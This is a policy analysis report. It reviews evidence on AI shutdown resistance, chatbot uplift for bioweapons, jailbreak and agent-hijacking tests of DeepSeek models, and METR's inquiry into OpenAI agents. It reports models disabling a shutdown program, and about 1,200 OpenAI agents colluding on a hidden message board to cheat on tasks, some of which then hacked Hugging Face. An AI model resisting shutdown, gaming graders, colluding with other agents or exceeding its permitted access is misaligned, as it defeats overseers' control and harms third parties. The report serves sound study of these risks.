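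In the US, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the government order them to do so. In his office's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu warned that AI systems can "even resist human intervention". The announcement supports this claim with recent incidents, including an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, rather than with Palisade's work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, mentioned tests in which models tried to copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown, but Palisade's maths test involved no copying.

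Palisade Research may have had more influence than these documents show. It describes informing policymakers as part of its work and says it has built relationships in Washington. It also depends on donations and exists to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, so it benefits when a finding like this one attracts attention. But its public statements were more measured than some of the speeches. In July 2025 it wrote that current models posed no significant threat to human control, though it feared that much more capable ones would.

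The case for a law like the Kill Switch Act depends only on how models behave. If a model sometimes disables a shutdown program, developers should put that program where the model cannot reach it, whatever the cause. The case for a ban on superintelligence depends on a much larger claim about the goals of future systems, and an experiment in which one added sentence cut o3's resistance from 79% to 7% offers very little support for that claim.

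## Studies of whether chatbots help novices make biological weapons

In 2023 a class at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots how someone with no scientific training could cause a pandemic. The exercise was tiny and had no comparison group, but two US senators were still citing it in 2025. Researchers have since run much better studies. The first suggested that chatbots added little to what people could already find online, but some of the newest evidence suggests this has changed.

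### The classroom exercise

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe three groups of three or four people, a mix of students and instructors, who worked separately. No one with graduate-level scientific training took part. Each group used one computer to question GPT-4 and other chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices. The chatbots named several viruses that might cause a pandemic and explained in outline how someone might obtain them. They occasionally refused to answer, but two groups bypassed the refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third encountered no refusals.

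In their abstract, Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such viruses "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Later in the paper they were more careful, writing that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They also said that the study was a qualitative classroom exercise with no registered plan and no detailed records, and nobody tested whether the chatbots' advice would have worked.

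Two of the five authors listed an affiliation with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The preprint recommends that outside experts test models before release, which is work SecureBio does. The connection is a reason for some caution, but the authors disclosed it, and people who worry about a danger often choose to work on reducing it.

### How the exercise reached Congress

About six weeks after the preprint came out, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. One would have required health officials to assess how people might use AI to develop pathogens and other weapons, and the other would have required a strategy for responding to such threats. The first also had sponsors from both parties in the House, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).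 The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) referred to "increasing warnings" when it announced the bills but named no study, so it is unclear whether the senators had the preprint in mind. The first bill is listed as defunct in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*.

The senators reintroduced the second bill in February 2025, and this time they cited the exercise. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), MIT students had found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training to develop potential pandemic viruses. The students had not developed any viruses. The announcement omitted the authors' statement that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the process, as well as two controlled studies that were by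 then a year old.

Other retellings were even looser. *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation article about Washington's response to AI, said that the students "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour".

### The missing comparison

The students learned a good deal from the chatbots, but they might have learned just as much from a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month, calls it "an open question" whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching people about research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It also gives good reasons to expect that chatbots would become better than search engines at this. They can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner, and mention things the user did not know to ask about.

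The important measure for policy is uplift, meaning how much a chatbot helps people beyond existing tools such as search engines. If 30% of people succeed at a task with a chatbot and 30% succeed with only the internet, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answers look alarming. To measure uplift, researchers need a control group without the chatbot. They should assign people to the groups at random so that the more capable people don't all end up in one group.

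### Three studies with control groups

RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, published the first such study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in January 2024. OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) a few days later. The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is a preprint on a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. In all three, the control group had only the internet, and the other group also had AI.

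| Study | Participants | AI models from | What the researchers measured | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 small teams | Summer 2023 | How workable a written attack plan was | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | June 2023 | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Experts 0.88 higher, students 0.25 higher; neither significant |
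| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Summer 2025 | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; not significant |

RAND's teams role-played attackers and wrote plans, which experts scored. According to DailyAI, the plans from teams with a chatbot were marginally less workable on average, and no team produced a plan that would have succeeded. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With only 15 teams, though, one unusually good team could have shifted the average noticeably.

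OpenAI's participants worked alone. The experts had doctorates and laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Each person answered five research questions, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but they used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had to work around the ordinary version's refusals. This makes it hard to tell how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise.

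OpenAI had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, but its conclusion was less reassuring than RAND's. It wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats. It also found that such information was easier to get online than it had expected, and inferred that a lack of laboratory access and skill was more likely to hold attackers back. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies were too limited to be considered conclusive.

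Active Site tested laboratory skill directly. Its participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

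Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and for 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The result for intermediate steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the 22 comparisons overlap, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

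The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped pay for the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. One of the senior authors works at METR.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. Researchers who find no significant difference between two groups have not shown that the groups are equal, because they may have tested too few people to detect a difference.

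Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Only nine people in total did. The researchers later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed the effect even if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished. By a rough calculation, 80% power would have required more than 600 participants.

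The range of plausible results is more informative than the label "not significant". The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after completion rates turned out to be low, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered. It still suggests that any benefit was modest, and it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

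Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend. That is fair for the intermediate steps, but on the main measure the AI group did slightly worse.

OpenAI's result depended on a statistical choice. Because OpenAI compared the groups on many measures, it required stronger evidence for each one, which is a standard way to avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. It disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also pointed out that researchers designed these methods to prevent false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be the worse mistake here. Officials reading such a study should therefore ask how large an effect it could have missed. OpenAI's study and Active Site's main measure could both have missed a fairly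 large one.

### Testing models that are already out of date

Active Site's trial held its last session in August 2025, and the preprint came out the following February. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running, according to a post by one of the preprint's authors, published by METR (2026). The author says developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million.

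One proposal is to run trials about every six months and use them to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. Developers would continue to run the quick tests on each new model. This plan would work only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and the trial results would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

Part of the trial will remain useful after new models come out. It measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The result also surprised specialists and forecasters with good track records, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one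 another's forecasts.

Whether the result still holds depends partly on why the AI group failed. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain only from experience. If so, better chatbots might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a planning step that needed only a computer. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

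Many of the failures therefore began with a bad plan, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio has warned about this danger since 2023, so it may have been inclined to look for such an explanation, but RAND's earlier study had pointed the other way. The 12 who succeeded may also have been more capable initially. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case for treating inexperience as a lasting barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

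### The evidence from 2026

Newer studies mostly find more uplift than those of 2024, though not all do, and the largest gains are on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks. It reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but the tests are so hard that these novices often came close to experts' scores or beat them. AI made no clear difference on one set, which asked for long written answers.

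The UK's AISI reported results closer to laboratory work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write workable instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also said that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. That second finding means little without a comparison, since five people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks without AI.

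Amazon obtained a more reassuring result in biology. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked there at the time, recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model and others only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which. In the biological part, which had 139 participants, the model provided no "material uplift". Under the study's strict definition, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one, so a moderate benefit could easily fall short. The model did meet the standard for radiological weapons, and Amazon says it added safeguards before release and retested. Publishing the radiological result makes the company's negative result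 in biology more credible.

Anthropic has reached a more worrying judgement about its own models. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. These conclusions come from the developer, not an independent trial, and a company may want to advertise how capable its products are. But the same judgement commits Anthropic to restricting who can use the model, which loses it customers.

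Models working alone now also outperform specialists on many written and computer-based tests. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and SecureBio reports that one unreleased model outperformed all the human experts it was compared with. But these scores are a poor guide to uplift. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties by early 2025, and it was among the models that Active Site's novices used a few months later with little success.

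Some developers have also started comparing new models with existing ones instead of with the internet. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection asked novices to write plans with either its new model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The company acknowledges that the study was small, found nothing statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether releasing a new model would increase the risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, each release may look harmless while the total uplift over the internet keeps growing.

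Researchers may also have focused on the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, all involving scientists, in which Anthropic found people using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. If the most likely attackers have degrees in biology, a trial that shows no uplift for novices would not be very reassuring.

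### Was the early warning right?

Soice and colleagues were right that chatbots would give non-scientists dangerous information and that refusals did little to prevent it. A few real conversations are enough to establish both points.

The preprint's broader warning was premature. The classroom exercise did not test whether chatbots made an attack any easier, and RAND detected no such effect using models from the same summer. RAND's study was too small to rule out an effect, but the classroom exercise is still not evidence of one. OpenAI's study found modest gains, but they were largest among experts, and the preprint was about non-experts.

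The warning looks better as a forecast now than it did in 2024. AISI's results and Anthropic's assessments suggest that AI has begun to give people with limited training real help, at least with planning. But this is because the models improved, and the students' one-hour exercise could not have shown how fast that would happen. The same class could have written an equally alarming report about search engines, and it would not look prescient now. Repeating Active Site's trial with current models and several times as many people would be the best test of whether the forecast has come true.

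Asking whether a study had a control group would have been much more useful to officials than asking whether it had been peer reviewed. No journal had reviewed the classroom exercise, RAND's report, OpenAI's study or Active Site's trial when each came out, so peer review would not have helped officials tell the weak study from the stronger ones. An official who ignored unreviewed work would have missed both the warning and the evidence against it.

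The exercise was a good enough reason in July 2023 to ask health officials for a risk assessment, which is inexpensive and could have led to better evidence. By February 2025 the senators had better sources, including a study in which OpenAI found only a mild and uncertain benefit from GPT-4 but warned that future systems might help attackers considerably more. Citing that study would have made a sounder argument for the same bill, because a preparedness strategy is mainly about what future systems might do.

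## Safety tests of DeepSeek and government purchasing

A modest doubt about a product may be enough for a government to reject it without proof that it is dangerous, because the government can buy something else. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised many doubts when it released R1 in January 2025. The model rivalled OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. Security firms published alarming tests of R1 within two weeks, and governments soon began to restrict it, mostly for reasons other than the test results.

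People can use R1 through DeepSeek's chatbot, which runs on the company's servers and sends them whatever the user types. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines. Some of the worries about DeepSeek apply only to the chatbot.

### Cisco's 50 prompts

The University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, an American networking and security company, published the best-known test on 31 January. Fortune (2025) and many other outlets covered it.

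The researchers picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other harms. For each, they used a program to search for a jailbreak, meaning a wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Cisco reports that the program succeeded with all 50. The team turned off the randomness in the model's answers to make the results easier to reproduce, and people helped check which answers counted as failures. The test cost less than $50.

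Cisco also tested other companies' models. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* report some of the results as percentages, which the table converts into counts. The last column shows the range of true rates consistent with each count.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Plausible true rate (95% interval) |
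|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 15% to 40% |

Headlines mostly compared R1 with o1-preview, which had the best score. R1 looks much less unusual beside Llama, an American open-weight model that resisted only two more requests than R1.

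Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. The team came from Robust Intelligence, a start-up Cisco had bought, and used a method similar to the one in AI Defense, a product Cisco sells. The write-up also recommends that businesses buy "third-party guardrails", which such products provide. But anyone could download R1 and run HarmBench on it, so exaggerating would have been a considerable risk for Cisco.

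Cisco's explanation for the result has much less evidence behind it than the result does. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" the model's safety, but did not test this. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse. Meta's model also did almost as badly, though Meta did not use DeepSeek's methods.

Other firms published tests in the same week. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks got R1 to write malware and phishing emails, and Enkrypt AI drew harmful content from it in 45% of tests. Both companies sell AI security. Enkrypt's figure is less than half of Cisco's, probably because Enkrypt used different requests and less persistent attacks, not because the companies disagree about the model. In February, *The Hidden Risks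 of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a longer academic preprint written partly by Cisco Research staff, tested R1 on several established safety benchmarks and against several kinds of attack.

### What 50 failures in 50 trials can show

When every trial ends the same way, even a sample of fifty rules out a wide range of possible rates for that outcome.

If R1's true failure rate on HarmBench requests is *p*, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is *p*⁵⁰. With a true rate of 80%, this would happen in about one of every 70,000 50-request tests. With a rate of 90%, it would happen in about one of every 200. The usual 95% interval excludes rates at which such a run would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.929, so the true rate is probably at least 93%.

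Cisco's sample was therefore big enough to support its main claim and to show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, since their intervals are far apart. It was too small to show that R1 was worse than Llama, because a difference of two requests could easily be luck.

The interval accounts only for the sampling error from drawing those 50 requests from HarmBench's 400. It does not make the 400 representative of any other set of requests. HarmBench consists of requests that a model ought to refuse, and a tax office that wants help summarising letters will send almost none of them. If Cisco had run all 400 and R1 had failed every time, the result would have no sampling error, but it still would not show how R1 handles the tax office's letters.

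The measure also limits what an official can conclude. Cisco's 100% is the share of requests for which its program found some wording that got R1 to comply, not the share of individual attempts that succeeded. R1 might well have refused an ordinary user who asked bluntly. Cisco also checked only whether R1 complied and did not measure uplift, the same gap that weakened the MIT exercise on pandemic viruses.

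Cisco's own researchers have since warned about relying on such numbers. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models, whose weights are not public, with both single messages and longer conversations. They found that the models ranked differently under the two methods, and concluded that success rates from single messages alone may not be enough for security decisions. An agency that compares two bidders using only one method could pick the less safe model.

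### CAISI's evaluation

In September 2025 the US government published its own tests. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

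NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to be hijacked, meaning that they followed malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
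- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

CAISI's 94% is close to Cisco's 100%, even though CAISI used different requests, a different jailbreak and a newer version of R1. This makes it very likely that DeepSeek's models of that period were easy to jailbreak. The agreement would be even more convincing if one of the testers had wanted the opposite result, as the drugmakers did when their ranitidine readings matched the FDA's. Cisco was selling protection against unsafe models, and CAISI was comparing American products with a foreign rival's.

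A Chinese institute, CAICT, might have provided that check. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT rated 15 Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek, and placed nine of the 15 in its medium-risk category. But CAICT anonymized most of the results, so outsiders cannot compare them with CAISI's.

Cisco's and CAISI's results differ more for American models. GPT-4o answered 86% of Cisco's harmful requests and Llama answered 96%, whereas the American models CAISI tested answered 8% of its harmful requests. This is probably mainly because CAISI chose newer models and left out Llama. CAISI's evaluation is good evidence against buying those three DeepSeek models without extra safeguards, but weak evidence that a model's country of origin predicts its safety.

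### CAISI's later tests

CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimates that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which reverses the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check it was running the model properly.

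The published evaluation covers capability and cost but not safeguards, so an agency worried about jailbreaks would have needed another source. One non-profit's *Security Stress Test* found that even low-skilled attackers nearly always got past V4 Pro's safeguards. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research found a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro but failed on two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6.

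CAISI did test safeguards when it evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with mixed results. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

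CAISI's evaluation is much more useful to a purchaser than Cisco's. For requests about hacking, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, kept the most effective, and measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which counting refusals would not have shown. CAISI also warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might have produced different results.

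The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters in place but tested the Chinese models without any added filters. It did this to reproduce how each would normally run, since a downloaded model comes with no filters. However, an agency could add its own, and the published scores would then no longer describe its system. Doctronic made a similar argument about its chatbot in Utah. In both cases, the remedy is to test the whole product.

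### A government evaluator's own interests

CAISI has interests of its own, though it does not sell security software. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had not tested the claim about relying on foreign AI. A jailbreak rate of 94% is a reason to avoid a particular model, wherever it comes from, and Cisco had found a similar rate in an American model.

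Its mandate adds to this tendency. CAISI has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its duties, which include representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Under the White House's AI plan, it must also publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Even if every test is fair, a body with those instructions will tend to publish more faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

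Some evidence suggests that this has not distorted the measurements. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. A body bent on helping American companies would be unlikely to publish either finding. CAISI also tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK's AISI. Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, so a foreign institute's involvement is a useful check, although Britain is a close ally and not neutral. NIST cautions that the preliminary estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

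An official can therefore put a good deal of trust in CAISI's numbers, but less in its choice of comparisons or in what ministers say about the results.

### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Neither Texas nor South Korea needed a jailbreak test to decide to restrict government use of DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, the same day Cisco published its test, and the governor objected to Chinese data harvesting. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February, soon after the first private tests. Its reasons, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), were data collection and possible leaks.

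The broadest US restriction came much later, in an order dated 24 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order, which DHS published in October, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

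DHS cited the risk to sensitive information when it ordered DeepSeek removed from federal civilian agency systems, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). It acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, after reviewing a recommendation from a federal purchasing council and "affiliated evidence". CAISI's tests may have been part of that evidence. But the stated reason would apply equally to a model that refused every harmful request, so it would be wrong to credit the safety tests with the ban.

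The concerns about DeepSeek call for different kinds of evidence, and the safety tests address only some of them.

| Concern | Does it apply to weights run on an agency's own servers? | Did Cisco or CAISI test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data reaches China | Not if the agency keeps the system isolated | No |
| Users can jailbreak the model | Yes | Both |
| Attackers can hijack an agent | Yes | CAISI |
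| Answers repeat Chinese government narratives | Yes | CAISI |
| The agency comes to depend on a Chinese supplier | Partly, since it keeps the weights but may want new versions | No |

The first row is the strongest reason to keep DeepSeek's own app off government computers, and an official can check it by finding out where the servers are and which laws apply to them. The DHS order also requires removing American companies' products that run DeepSeek's weights in American data centres. The first row is a weaker reason for that. A better one is that nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden behaviour, and agencies have other models to choose from.

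China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and accused the US of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Zhang (2026) in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. The ministry is objecting to the use of origin as a reason for the ban, so evidence about jailbreak rates could not address its complaint.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE.

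The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. This is a real burden, but a much smaller one than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts.

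The chairmen also drew on tests by independent researchers, who had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding matters more to a government purchaser than Cisco's result, because the fault could harm an agency whose staff never try to misuse the model.

The chairmen cite an assessment by NIST and an American developer, which found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The model refused about 95% of harmful requests at first, but for an estimated $4,400 someone could cut that rate to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious danger to the public, but a weak argument about purchasing, because hackers can download the model whether or not a federal agency uses it, and people can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models.

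In 2025 Lutnick argued that DeepSeek was dangerous to rely on because it trailed far behind. Fourteen months later the chairmen warned that Chinese models had become too capable to ignore. Both could be right, since users can be harmed when a weak model fails, and a strong model can help attackers. But the officials drew the same conclusion from opposite findings, so the findings probably didn't decide it.

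According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and evaluating them systematically. If Congress adopted both, a favorable evaluation could help a Chinese model enter federal use only through the narrow waiver that the chairmen propose. Evaluations would still help to judge what hackers can do with these models and to warn private companies that remain free to use them.

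### What purchasing rules ask for

The federal rule on DeepSeek now depends on who made the product, so even a perfect safety score would not make it eligible without an exception. For other models, the government is still working out how to use test results. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to AI. GSA says the aim is to develop clearer and more consistent ways to test systems before agencies use them. The agreement commits the two bodies to better testing, but not to setting a score that a model must reach.

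GSA has also drafted new terms for buying large language models. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reports that contractors had until 3 August to comment and still wanted changes. The draft is not binding, so suppliers cannot yet treat it as a final list of required tests.

In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies exclude a supplier that threatens national security, usually with a minister's agreement. This too is a judgement about the supplier, and the Act does not require an outside evaluation of the product to support it.

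Neither country's rules prevent a purchasing officer from asking for better evidence. Cisco's test cost less than $50, so an agency could ask each bidder to let outsiders run a similar test on the exact system it is offering, including its filters. The agency could add prompts that resemble its own work and check whether instructions hidden in documents can hijack the system. If a bidder refused, the agency could choose another without having to prove anything about the first.

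## METR's investigation inside OpenAI

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download them. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company in July 2026, only OpenAI had the main model behind the attack and the records of what the agents had done. OpenAI let METR investigators examine many of those records, and METR published its report on 26 August. The report contains much that outsiders could not otherwise have learned. But OpenAI decided which records the investigators saw and how long they had, and it could remove material from their report.

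### The incident

OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The company intended each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat on the tasks, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

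Hugging Face also investigated. It said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had apparently been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. METR's investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and they concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had got them. Hugging Face's inference was sensible given what it could see, but it couldn't see the agents' reasoning, which was on OpenAI's computers.

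### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July but spent six there, over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, as well as the messages and files from the board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

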